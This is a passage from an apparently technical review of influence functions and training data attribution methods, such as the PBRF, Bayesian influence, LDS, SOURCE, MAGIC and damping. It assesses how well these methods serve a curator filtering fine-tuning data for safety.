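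On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. The test itself probably contributed to these low correlations. When Basu and colleagues trained the model for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing anything, its loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. Changes of that size could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph.

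In all of these tests, "retraining" meant a short period of further training from the finished weights. On Iris it was 7,500 steps after the original 60,000. For the larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 it was 6% of the original steps, and on ImageNet it was about 5% of the original training time. Basu and colleagues reported that training from scratch gave similar correlations where they checked. But the two procedures can give different answers, as in the example with a = 1 and a + b = 3, and later work found large differences between them.

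### Was the test itself unreliable?

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They attribute the earlier trend to a lack of repetition, which is plausible because each of the original correlations came from at most 25 flowers.

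However, Epifano and colleagues computed the scores for only the last layer and retrained only that layer. Fitting a classifier's last layer while the others stay fixed is normally a convex problem, so their experiment avoided much of the non-convexity in dispute. It is weak evidence that depth is harmless when all the weights can change.

They also criticised two ways researchers check influence scores. The first is Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings. In one example, two networks both had a correlation of about 0.85, although the predicted effects were close to the measured ones in the first network and far from them in the second. This is a serious problem for anyone who needs the size of an effect, but less so for a curator who needs only a ranking. The second is measuring effects by resuming training from the finished weights. On MNIST, the test loss jumped sharply when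 training resumed, which suggests that the weights had left their original minimum. If so, the measured change is a poor standard for judging the scores.

Epifano and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures may come from the validation procedure. This weakens the case against influence functions but does not show that their scores are accurate. In their own experiments, larger networks still did poorly, and only a small fully connected network on MNIST had a significant correlation. They could not determine exactly where or why the procedure fails.

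### The proximal Bregman response

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) found that influence scores computed with damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix are often accurate estimates of the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) rather than of the effect of retraining.

Let θˢ be the weights when training stops, whether or not it has converged. The response to changing the weight of example z by ε is the θ that minimises

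(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) |θ − θˢ|².

As before, ε = −1/n removes the example.

The first term keeps the model's outputs on the training data close to what they were. Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence between the new output y and the old output yˢ for example i:

D(y, yˢ) = L(y) − L(yˢ) − ∇L(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ).

The Bregman divergence is the amount by which the loss at the new output exceeds a straight-line prediction from the old one. It is zero if the output stays the same and, for the usual losses, never negative, so θˢ is the minimum when ε is zero, even if training stopped early. With the loss used for language models, including this term has the same effect as training the model on its own earlier probabilities instead of the real labels.

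The second term changes the weight of z. With a negative ε, minimising the whole expression pushes the loss on z upwards, so the model partly unlearns the example. The third term is a penalty for moving the weights, and λ is the damping constant. If one replaces the network with its straight-line approximation around θˢ and the loss with a quadratic, the solution is

Δ = −ε (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ),

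which is the damped Gauss-Newton influence formula.

The example with 1, 2 and 9 shows how the response can differ from the result of retraining. If training has reached the minimum at 4 and there is no damping, removing the 9 gives a response of 1.5, the same as retraining. If training stopped at 3.5, the response is 0.75, while retraining to convergence still gives 1.5. They differ because the calculation subtracts the effect of the 9 from 3.5, as if 3.5 were the minimum for the full dataset.

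Bae and colleagues measured how much each assumption contributes to the difference between leave-one-out retraining and the influence estimate. They removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and changed the procedure in five steps, starting with retraining from the initial weights and ending with an influence estimate from the LiSSA solver. After each step they measured how far the network's outputs on the training data had moved.

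| Source of difference | What the step changes | Small network, FashionMNIST | ResNet-20, MNIST | Transformer, Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Training starts from the finished weights | 2.97 | 4.43 | 57.9 |
| Proximity gap | A penalty limits movement of the weights | 0.39 | 4.06 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | The Bregman term replaces the training loss | 0.41 | 4.94 | 61.7 |
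| Linearisation error | A straight line approximates the response | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.0 |
| Solver error | LiSSA approximates the solution | 0.01 | 0.00 | 3.3 |

The distances are comparable only within a column because the networks have different kinds of output. In the Transformer, a two-layer language model, linearisation and solver errors made up about 5% of the total, so even there the linear approximation was a minor problem for single examples. For logistic regression, which is convex, all five differences were zero to three decimal places.

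For five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, influence scores matched the PBRF more closely than they matched retraining. Their Spearman correlations were 0.52 to 0.99 with the PBRF, −0.08 to 0.12 with retraining from the initial weights, and −0.51 to 0.58 with further training from the finished weights. This test used random examples, which usually have very little effect, so it was harder than that of Basu and colleagues, who measured the highest-scoring examples. Bae and colleagues found no strong relation between depth and the differences, but they agree that weight decay makes influence estimates match retraining better.

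### What this means for a curator

An influence estimate that agrees with the PBRF has been calculated accurately, but it may still mispredict the effect of removing an example, which is what a curator needs to know. A curator who filters a fine-tuning set usually retrains from the pretrained model, so the warm-start gap applies. The proximity gap applies too, because ordinary training has no penalty that keeps the weights close to those of the previous model.

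The Bregman term also preserves behaviour that a curator may want to change. It keeps outputs close to those of the trained model on every training example, including the one that is supposed to be missing. If the trained model is unsafe, some of these outputs may be part of the problem, and retraining on the filtered data does not constrain the model to keep them.

Bae and colleagues argue that the non-convergence gap partly counts in favour of influence scores, because further training changes a model whatever data one removes, and someone studying a single example would want to ignore that change. They tested this by training four small networks further, once with the example and once without it, and taking the difference. The Spearman correlation with the scores was 0.52 to 0.75, compared with −0.14 to 0.57 when they trained further only without the example. The correlation for the paired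 runs is more relevant to a curator, who also compares two training runs of equal length. But all of these runs started from the finished weights, so the result leaves out the warm-start gap.

Some uses of influence estimates do not require predicting the effect of retraining. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the images in a small MNIST training set and ranked the images by their estimated influence on their own loss. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with about 20% expected in a random sample of the same size. Someone who reads the flagged examples before deciding what to delete can correct the ranking's mistakes, which automatic deletion would not catch.

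In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) use influence scores, which they justify by the PBRF, to weight the examples that define a direction in a model's activations. They then steer the model along that direction as it generates text. Because they do not retrain the model, the difference between the PBRF and retraining matters much less to them than to a curator.

### Sampling in place of the inverse Hessian

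Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting the Hessian. Their method, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, makes many small random changes to the trained weights and records which losses rise and fall together. It samples weights w with a probability proportional to

exp(−β Σᵢ L(zᵢ, w) − (γ/2) |w − θˢ|²),

so the likeliest samples fit the training data well and stay close to the finished weights. The score is

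score(z) = −Cov(L(z, w), f(w)),

where Cov is the covariance across the samples. An example scores positively if the behaviour tends to be stronger in the samples where the example's loss is lower.

The program draws samples by starting from the finished weights and taking repeated small steps. Each step follows the gradient on a random batch, pulls the weights back towards θˢ and adds noise. At every draw, the program computes the loss of each training example and the value of f. It usually runs several independent chains of draws and combines them.

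In the example with 1, 2 and 9, with β = 1 and γ = 0, the samples have a mean of 4 and a variance of 1/3. The covariance between the loss on 9 and the estimate is −5/3, so the score is 1.67, the same as the influence formula's estimate of how much the 9 contributes.

This method works with a singular Hessian because it never inverts the matrix. It also includes effects that a first-order expansion misses. But flat directions still affect it, because only γ limits how far the samples spread along them. Kreer and colleagues show that, under a Gaussian approximation, the leading term of their score is the damped influence formula with γ as the damping constant. The method therefore still depends on an arbitrary constant, which plays a similar role to damping.

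For a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian scores predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC did, and better than TRAK or gradient similarity, though every method's accuracy varied widely between random seeds. The Bayesian method did worse on language. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Pythia-14M on 100 random halves of a set of 4,096 Wikipedia passages. Even with the best settings from a wide search, the Bayesian method had an LDS of 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for gradient similarity. The sampling covered only the attention weights, which may explain part of the shortfall, though Kreer and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of sampling well in language models.

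The user must choose the step size, β, γ, and the number and length of the chains. β and γ define the distribution of the samples, so changing either changes what the score estimates. In the paper's experiments, γ ranged from 300 to 50,000, and Kreer and colleagues say there is no rigorous way yet to choose it.

The computation the method requires also limits its use for curation. In a timing test with 400 training passages and 18 targets, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models because it has no curvature matrices to fit. But every draw requires running the model on every training example. At the 2,000 draws used in that test, scoring the 939,344 prompts in the Tulu 3 fine-tuning set would take about 1.9 billion forward passes.

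### Recent tests on language models

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how a 67-million-parameter language model learns grammar, describes its scores as approximations of the PBRF, not of leave-one-out retraining. To validate the scores, the study trained 270 models with different groups of sentences removed, but it still warns that the scores do not predict how large the effect of retraining will be.

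In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether high-scoring examples contain the property that the model learned from them. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. One pattern was the use of words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative context. The largest model preferred the correct sentence in 86% of test pairs when trained on the full data, but in only 54% when trained without the relevant sentences, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

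They then took the test items that only the model with the full data got right, and examined the ten highest-scoring training sentences for each. For "there are" sentences with quantifiers such as "few", up to 86% of those training sentences contained the pattern. The figure was at most 51% for words such as "anymore", 30% for reflexives such as "himself", and 35% for facts. The scores came from the difference between a correct sentence and an incorrect one. For reflexives and words such as "anymore", ranking by the correct sentence alone was not enough.

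Curvature helped in these tests, where K-FAC was the best of three gradient-based methods on all four grammatical patterns and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. But a standard keyword search found reflexives perfectly. Some of the gradient-based methods' apparent mistakes were reasonable, since a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Still, a filter that used these methods to remove only reflexives would delete that sentence by mistake. Sindlinger and colleagues used one random seed and small models, so the percentages may not hold for the much larger models that developers fine-tune for safety.

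## How well the scores agree with retraining

Researchers test influence scores by changing the training data, retraining the model, and comparing the result with what the scores predicted. Early tests removed one example at a time. Most tests now use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced along with TRAK.

### How the LDS works

For one target behaviour f, calculating the LDS takes four steps:

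1. Draw m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training set, all of the same size. Half the full set is a common choice.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure f on it.
3. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the examples it contains. This sum, g(S), is the method's prediction.
4. Rank the subsets by f and by g, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

In symbols,

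LDS = ρ( [f(S₁), …, f(Sₘ)], [g(S₁), …, g(Sₘ)] ), with g(S) = Σ score(z) over all z in S.

When there are many targets, the reported LDS is the average over them.

In the example with the numbers 1, 2 and 9, the scores for "a high estimate" were −3, −2 and +5. Summing them gives predictions of −5, +2 and +3 for the subsets {1, 2}, {1, 9} and {2, 9}, and training on those subsets gives estimates of 1.5, 5 and 5.5. The predictions and estimates rank the subsets in the same order, so the LDS is 1, even though the formula understated the effect of every removal by a third.

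Correlating scores with leave-one-out effects requires a separate retraining for every example, and each retraining measures a tiny effect. Retraining on random halves of the data produces larger differences, because the halves differ from each other in thousands of examples. If the examples' effects vary around zero and add up, the outcomes for random halves of n examples spread about √n/2 times as widely as the effects of removing single examples. For 50,000 examples that is a factor of 112, while the random variation between training runs is no larger. Researchers can also reuse the retrained models to test any number of methods and targets.

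Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough to estimate the linear datamodeling score (LDS), because the average over many targets stabilizes quickly. A curator usually has only one target, such as a set of unsafe responses, and so can't average over many. With 100 subsets, the standard error of a single weak correlation is about 0.1, so an LDS of 0.2 would be barely distinguishable from zero.

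### What a curator can conclude from an LDS

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) found in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* that predictions and retrained outputs roughly follow a joint normal distribution. An LDS can therefore be converted into the probability that a method correctly picks which of two random subsets will produce more of the behaviour. That probability is about 60% at an LDS of 0.3, 66% at 0.46 and 91% at 0.96, compared with 50% for guessing.

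A method can have a good LDS and still misrank the examples a curator would remove, because LDS is measured on random subsets and a curator removes examples from one end of the ranking. Suppose ten of 1,000 training examples each raise the rate of unsafe replies by 10 units, and each of the other 990 raises or lowers it by 1. Method A scores the ten correctly and gives the rest a random +1 or −1. Method B scores the 990 correctly and scores the ten as zero. On random halves of the training set, A's predictions correlate with the outcomes at about 0.50 and B's at about 0.71. B has the higher LDS, but only A would find the ten examples worth removing.

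Conversely, filtering may work well despite a modest LDS if a few examples matter a great deal and the method finds them. It would therefore be misleading to read an LDS as the share of harmful examples a filter will catch or the share of the harm it will remove.

An LDS also depends on how much data each subset leaves out. A method that predicts the effect of removing a random 1% almost perfectly may do much worse at 20% or 50%, so scores from tests with different subset sizes are not comparable.

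### Training noise in single-example tests

Two training runs on identical data produce different models because the initial weights and batch order are random. If this variation is larger than the effect of removing an example, even a perfect method will seem to disagree with retraining.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how often removing a training image changed the loss on a test image by more than the variation between models would explain. They used 150 images of three handwritten digits and 500 small photographs from CIFAR-10, few enough to retrain a model without each image in turn. For each version of the data, they took the last five checkpoints from each of ten training runs.

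In a small convolutional network, few pairs of images showed a clear, repeatable effect of one on the other. When the runs started from different initial weights, the average p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs, far above the conventional threshold of 0.05. When only the batch order varied, the averages were 0.025 and 0.49.

Fine-tuning starts from fixed pretrained weights, which removes most of the variation from initialization, but batch order alone can still vary the results enough to hide a training example's effect. When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer with low-rank adapters on digit images and varied only the batch order, the average p-value was 0.79.

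A score's stability across seeds is not evidence that it is accurate. On the digits, the cosine between gradients was stable, with an average p-value of 0.003, while the true leave-one-out effects were noisy, with an average of 0.33. A method that gives a curator the same ranking from several seeds may just be insensitive to the noise in the effects it is meant to predict.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that no method's average score correlated with the average leave-one-out effect. They conclude that none of the methods reliably captures the true effects. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) explain such failures differently in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*: "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset barely shifts the range of models that training can produce, so measuring the shift takes a great many runs. Ten runs with five checkpoints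 each are probably too few for most pairs, so the lack of correlation could be due to noise in the measured effects as much as to errors in the scores.

### How noise lowers the LDS

Training noise affects the LDS as well, but there its effect is calculable. Write F(S) for the average output over all possible training runs on subset S. A tester who trains R models per subset and averages them gets F(S) plus some leftover noise. The noise has no connection with the method's predictions, so it leaves their covariance with the outputs unchanged. It does make the outputs more spread out, and a correlation is a covariance divided by the two spreads. Vary and colleagues therefore use the classical formula

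observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R),

where λ is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance of F between subsets.

They estimated λ from 12,000 retrained models for CIFAR-10 and 8,000 each for QNLI (a test of whether a sentence answers a question) and WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles). The table shows their median ratios and the fraction of the true correlation that remains visible.

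| Data and model | Noise-to-signal ratio λ | One run per subset | Five runs | Twenty runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.475 | 0.770 | 0.924 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.848 | 0.963 | 0.990 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.917 | 0.982 | 0.995 |

On CIFAR-10, even a perfect attribution method would score only 0.475 in a test with one training run per subset, and 0.77 with the usual five. Low agreement with retraining on CIFAR-10 is therefore partly due to the test itself.

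Noise explains much less of the gap between the LDS and 1 for the two language models. EK-FAC, averaged over ten models, had a five-run LDS of 0.464 on WikiText-2. Dividing by 0.963 to correct for noise raises this only to about 0.48, so nearly all of the gap comes from the method. One likely reason noise matters less here is that the language models started from pretrained weights, while ResNet-9 started from random ones. Safety fine-tuning also starts from pretrained weights, but λ depends on the behaviour being measured as well. A rate of unsafe replies, counted from sampled answers, has sampling noise that a loss does not.

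The same arithmetic shows why the effect of removing a single image is so hard to measure. A random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images gives λ = 3.43. If the images' effects are additive, the variance from removing one image is 1/12,500 of the variance between halves, so the noise would be roughly 200 times as large as a typical image's effect.

A tester can correct for the noise without training many more models. Two runs per subset are enough to estimate the variance between runs, which the tester subtracts from the variance of the outputs. Vary and colleagues reproduced the standard five-run LDS this way with between a fifth and half as many retrainings. They also corrected a smaller bias, which makes the Spearman correlation too close to zero when there are few subsets. On CIFAR-10, estimates from 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as estimates from 96 without it.

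### Averaging scores over several models

Influence scores are themselves noisy because they depend on which trained model supplied the gradients. A simple remedy, called ensembling, is to train several models with different seeds, score the data with each, and average the scores.

If c is the noise-to-signal ratio of a single model's scores, averaging over E models gives a correlation of about

(correlation with no scoring noise) / √(1 + c/E).

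With c = 1, going from one model to ten would raise the LDS by about 35%, and going from ten to a hundred would add less than 5%. Vary and colleagues could forecast the LDS of larger ensembles from as few as two members, usually to within 0.008. TRAK with a single model per member was noisier and needed five members on CIFAR-10. A curator could use such a forecast to decide whether more models are worth training.

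Each ensemble member requires one fine-tuning run and one scoring pass. For the 8-billion-parameter model in *Tulu 3*, ten runs would take 1,920 GPU-hours before any scoring. Ensembling predicts the average over runs, which suits a curator who will retrain with a new seed. It cannot remove errors that all the members share, such as those from the influence formula.

### SOURCE: approximate unrolling

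Another way to improve agreement is to model the training run instead of only its final weights. Unrolled differentiation follows the effect of an example from the step where the model trained on it to the end of the run. Let r be the change in the weights caused by giving the example slightly more weight. With plain gradient descent, each step updates it to

r_new = (I − ηH) r − (η/B) g(z),

where H is the curvature on the current batch and B is the batch size. The last term appears only when the batch contains z. The first term shows how later training wears the effect away. With a step size of 0.1, a change along a direction with curvature 1 shrinks by 10% per step, and only 12% of it is left after 20 steps. Along a direction with curvature 0.01, 98% is left.

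Exact unrolling needs the curvature at every step, which is expensive for a long run. Bae and Grosse, who had worked on the proximal Bregman response, developed SOURCE with two other researchers to avoid this. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature and the gradients as constant within each. Over a segment of K steps, a direction with curvature h then keeps a fraction e^(−ηKh) of the earlier change, and the example's gradient contributes in proportion to

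(1 − e^(−ηKh)) / h.

SOURCE's factor is close to 1/h, the factor in the influence formula, when ηKh is large, and close to ηK when ηKh is small, which gives a plain dot product as in TracIn. In a perfectly flat direction the factor is ηK, which is finite, so the length of training replaces the arbitrary damping constant used in other methods. SOURCE also allows for training that stopped early.

SOURCE averages over the batches within a segment, so it does not reproduce the exact batch order of a single run. Vary and colleagues used three segments with two checkpoints each, and averaged the scores over up to 30 runs to predict the average outcome.

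### MAGIC: exact gradients through training

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the effect of each example's weight on one run exactly, to first order. They fix the initial weights, the batch order and every other source of randomness, which makes the final model a definite function of the data weights. The calculation then runs backwards through training:

1. Compute the gradient of f with respect to the final weights.
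2. Go back one step, reload the weights and the batch, and calculate how f would change if each example in that batch had counted slightly more.
3. Convert the gradient of f into a gradient with respect to the weights before that step, and repeat until the start of training.
4. Add up each example's contributions over all the steps.

Storing the weights at every step would take too much space, so the program saves a few and recomputes the rest. The number of stored states grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

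When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10 and retrained, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. When they fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B with adapters on instruction data, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. The agreement fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, the share that SafeTulu's curators removed. It fell because MAGIC uses the exact slope to predict a straight-line response, and the true response curves away from that line.

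These figures come from an easier test than the LDS of Vary and colleagues. Every retraining used the same random choices, so λ was zero. This put TRAK and EK-FAC at a disadvantage, because they are better suited to predicting an average over runs. With a new seed for every run, removing 1% of the data would be a very poor test, because it produces only about 1/25 of the variance that training on random halves does.

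One backward calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Ilyas and Engstrom count this as a serious limitation, because every test example needs its own calculation. A curator needs only one for a whole target set, because the average loss over the set is a single number. Memory is the harder limit. Liu and colleagues could not run MAGIC on a 1.5-billion-parameter model using a GPU with 183 GB of memory. Training must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data weights, which it does not do under many standard recipes. Training for a few hundred steps first can fix this, but the scores then leave out the data from those steps.

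### Errors from the optimizer and the length of the run

Most unrolling methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers train language models with AdamW. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that this mismatch was a major source of error. Their method, AdamW-influence, follows an example's effect through the weights and both of AdamW's running averages. They tested it by removing an example from one step of a fixed run and replaying the remaining steps.

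On GPT-2, the rank correlation between the scores and the retraining results rose from 0.37–0.48 with the plain version to 0.73–0.84 with the AdamW version. On Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned on instruction data, it rose from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67. The best Llama result came from the lowest learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the worst from 6 × 10⁻⁶. Each training step adds a small linearisation error, which is larger for larger steps, and these errors accumulate over the run.

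This suggests choosing data during training and looking only a few steps ahead. When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on Tulu 3 data, online selection with AdamW-influence gave lower perplexity (better prediction of the text) than ranking all the data over the full run. However, perplexity measures general fit and is only weak evidence about refusals.

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of the length problem. The team trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then applied MAGIC to the full 30,518-step run of an 86-million-parameter model. The backward gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the gradient's size stopped the overflow, but the scores were still inaccurate. The LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another,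 neither distinguishable from zero with only 12 subsets.

The method worked over short stretches. With a 152-million-parameter model, the median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four 100-step windows and at least 0.99 in three of them. Plain gradient dot products, which Lee and colleagues tried in two of the windows, scored only 0.21 and 0.13.

### From one run to another

A curator normally retrains with a new seed, so a ranking that is right for one run is useful only if it also holds for the new run. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. The rankings from different runs had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09, and their top 5% overlapped about as much as expected by chance. MAGIC's scores could therefore be useless for the next run even if they are nearly perfect for the run that produced them.

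Patterns across whole categories of data did carry over to retraining. Fully worked arithmetic examples and isolated arithmetic facts were consistently over-represented among the blocks with extreme scores, both helpful and harmful. When Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random deletion. A curator who looked only at the harmful end of the ranking would have found many worked examples and might have deleted the category the model needed most.

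The models in this test were small and learned arithmetic from scratch. Rankings may carry over better from one run to another when a large pretrained model is fine-tuned with a low learning rate, because the runs then stay closer together. A curator can check this with little compute by scoring the data in two runs and comparing the rankings. The curator could also repeat the original run with the same random choices and set the weights of the unwanted examples to zero. MAGIC predicts the result of this kind of rerun, at least for small removals, but any improvement may be specific to that run.

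Ilyas and Engstrom point out that if a method perfectly predicts single runs, averaging its scores over many seeds perfectly predicts the average across runs. But if the rankings for individual runs are almost unrelated, most of each score is specific to its run, and getting a stable average would take many runs.

### Predicting the whole range of outcomes

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that attribution should predict how removing data changes the distribution of models that training can produce, not just the average. They train several models on the full data, estimate how each would change without a given example, and compare the outputs with and without that estimated change. They can compare the averages, the variances, or the overall distance between the two distributions.

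The data points that most affect a model's average prediction can differ from those that most affect how much its predictions vary between training runs. In a small regression problem, removing one point changed the average most, while removing another hardly changed the average but made the predictions vary far more. On handwritten digits, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to choose images whose removal was predicted to make the outputs less variable, and the outputs did vary less after retraining without those images.

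The standard LDS compares only averages, so it would miss such examples. This could matter for safety because a developer releases one model. If removing some data leaves the average refusal rate unchanged but makes one training run in ten much worse, even a method with an excellent LDS might not detect this. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose versions of the LDS for variance and for distance, but have tried them only on small networks.

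They also justify influence functions without assuming a convex loss. Under certain conditions, including a suitably shrinking step size and convergence to a local minimum, the unrolled effect of an example approaches the influence formula, apart from a component along flat directions. In a regression test, the correlation between the two reached about 0.9 late in training. The proof is for plain gradient descent, and a short fine-tuning run with AdamW is far from meeting its conditions.

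### Current results

The table covers three kinds of test. The first trains new models on random subsets of the data. The second repeats one run with the same random choices but leaves out a random part of the data. The third repeats one run with a single example left out, so its figures are not LDS values. Where a row lists several methods or models, the figures are in the same order.

| Test | Method | Model and data | Correlation | Source |
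|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDS, random subsets | EK-FAC, ten models | GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.46 | Vary and colleagues |
| LDS, random subsets | EK-FAC / LoRIF / LoGra / dot product | GPT-2, 232,585 texts | 0.39 / 0.34 / 0.31 / 0.06 | Li and colleagues |
| LDS, random subsets | EK-FAC / gradient similarity / Bayesian | Pythia-14M, Wikipedia | 0.22 / 0.20 / 0.11 | Kreer and colleagues |
| LDS, one run repeated | MAGIC | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
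| LDS, one run repeated | MAGIC | Gemma-2B, instruction data | 0.97 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| LDS, one run repeated | MAGIC, 100-step windows | 152M model, web text and arithmetic | 0.86 to 0.99 | Lee and colleagues |
| LDS, one run repeated | MAGIC, full run, limited gradient | 86M model, web text and arithmetic | 0.17 to 0.22 | Lee and colleagues |
| One example, one run | AdamW-influence | GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.73 to 0.84 | Deng and colleagues |
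| One example, one run | AdamW-influence | Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.28 to 0.67 | Deng and colleagues |
| One example, one run | AdamW-influence, all weights | GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.85 | Liu and colleagues |
| One example, one run | MAGIC | GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.83 | Liu and colleagues |
| One example, one run | AdamW-influence, sampled weights | GPT-2 / Qwen2.5-1.5B / OLMo 3 7B, WikiText-2 | 0.76 / 0.64 / 0.63 | Liu and colleagues |
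| One example, one run | SOURCE | GPT-2 / Qwen2.5-1.5B, WikiText-2 | 0.77 / 0.28 | Liu and colleagues |
| One example, one run | EK-FAC | GPT-2 / Qwen2.5-1.5B / OLMo 3 7B, WikiText-2 | 0.66 / 0.43 / 0.40 | Liu and colleagues |

In the tests by Liu and colleagues, agreement was lower for the two larger models. Sampling the weights helped keep AdamW-influence practical. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it took 103 seconds and reached an agreement of 0.64, while SOURCE took almost eight hours and reached 0.28. But each training run had only 512 short texts and 16 updates, with a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Single-run predictions are easiest under those conditions, whereas a safety fine-tuning run can have thousands of updates.

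The LDS tests on random subsets are the most like a curator's situation, because they use new models and large random removals. Their best result for a language model is 0.46, with 124 million parameters. The language-model tests also used losses on ordinary text, benchmark questions or arithmetic as targets, not refusals or harmful replies.

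## How damping, checkpoints, loss and tokens change the ranking

The influence formula leaves the user to choose how much damping to add, which checkpoint to take gradients from, which loss to differentiate, and how to combine the scores of a text's tokens. Each choice can change which training examples rank highest.

### A ranking that flips

Suppose a model has two weights, with curvature 1 along the first and 0.001 along the second, and the target gradient is (1, 1). Example A has gradient (1, 0) and example B has gradient (0, 0.1). With damping λ, A scores 1/(1 + λ) and B scores 0.1/(0.001 + λ).

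| Damping λ | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.99 | B |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | A |

A overtakes B at λ = 0.11. Damping of 0.1 cuts A's score by 9% and B's by 99%, because it is a tenth of the curvature along A's direction and a hundred times the curvature along B's. As λ grows further, both denominators approach λ and the ranking becomes that of a plain dot product, in which A scores ten times as much as B. Increasing the damping therefore moves the method gradually from the influence formula towards gradient similarity.

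Heavy damping can be the better choice. B's score of 100 assumes that retraining would move the second weight all the way to its new minimum, but a short run would stop long before that. If the step size times the number of steps is 5, A scores 0.99 and B 0.50 with SOURCE's factor.

Stopping an iterative solver early adds damping beyond the λ the user set. In this example, with λ = 0 and a scaling factor of 1, LiSSA computes A's score correctly at once, but its score for B is 0.60 after five steps and 9.6 after 100. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes this hidden damping and reports that the low-curvature directions, which it affects most, are essential for good influence estimates. Two people who use the same λ can therefore get different rankings if one runs the solver for longer.

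### Choosing the damping

Wang and colleagues tested how much such settings matter by varying them for TracIn, TRAK, LoGra and three versions of influence functions. They used three benchmarks: a small network on handwritten digits, a ResNet-9 on two classes of photographs (CIFAR-2), and GPT-2 on WikiText-2. They judged each setting by its LDS, the rank correlation with retraining, using 50 retrained models.

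Raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of influence functions computed with conjugate gradient. The default damping in the original papers ranges from zero for TRAK to 0.01 for conjugate gradient, so a comparison of methods at their defaults is partly a comparison of damping values.

The best damping also depends on the size of the projection. Park and colleagues found that TRAK could get worse when the projection kept more dimensions, even though a larger projection loses less information. Wang and colleagues found that TRAK with 8,192 dimensions does badly when damping is low but beats smaller projections when damping is well tuned. The extra dimensions make the curvature matrix closer to singular, so the scores depend more on damping. Someone who tuned the projection size without damping would therefore have chosen a projection that was too small.

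Tuning is hard because the usual way to test a setting is to retrain the model, which attribution was meant to avoid. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter *Tulu 3* model on 50 random halves of its data would take about 4,800 GPU-hours. The same 50 models can be used to test any number of damping values, but a curator with enough compute to train them could use it to test candidate filters directly.

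Wang and colleagues propose a way to choose λ without retraining. In their experiments, the LDS often rose to a single peak as λ increased and then fell. They derived a sufficient condition for it to be still rising, which is that a quantity that depends on retrained models exceeds a number ξ that needs only the trained model:

ξ = t₂ / √(t₁t₃), with tₖ = Σᵢ σᵢ fᵢ² / (σᵢ + λ)ᵏ.

Here σᵢ is the curvature along direction i, as estimated by the empirical Fisher, and fᵢ is the target gradient's component in that direction. ξ lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when λ is so large that every direction gets nearly the same divisor, and low when a few nearly flat directions get far smaller divisors than the rest. The rule replaces the unknown quantity with 0.5 and picks the λ that brings ξ, averaged over a set of targets, closest to 0.5. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 work about as well, because ξ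 changes quickly with λ in that range.

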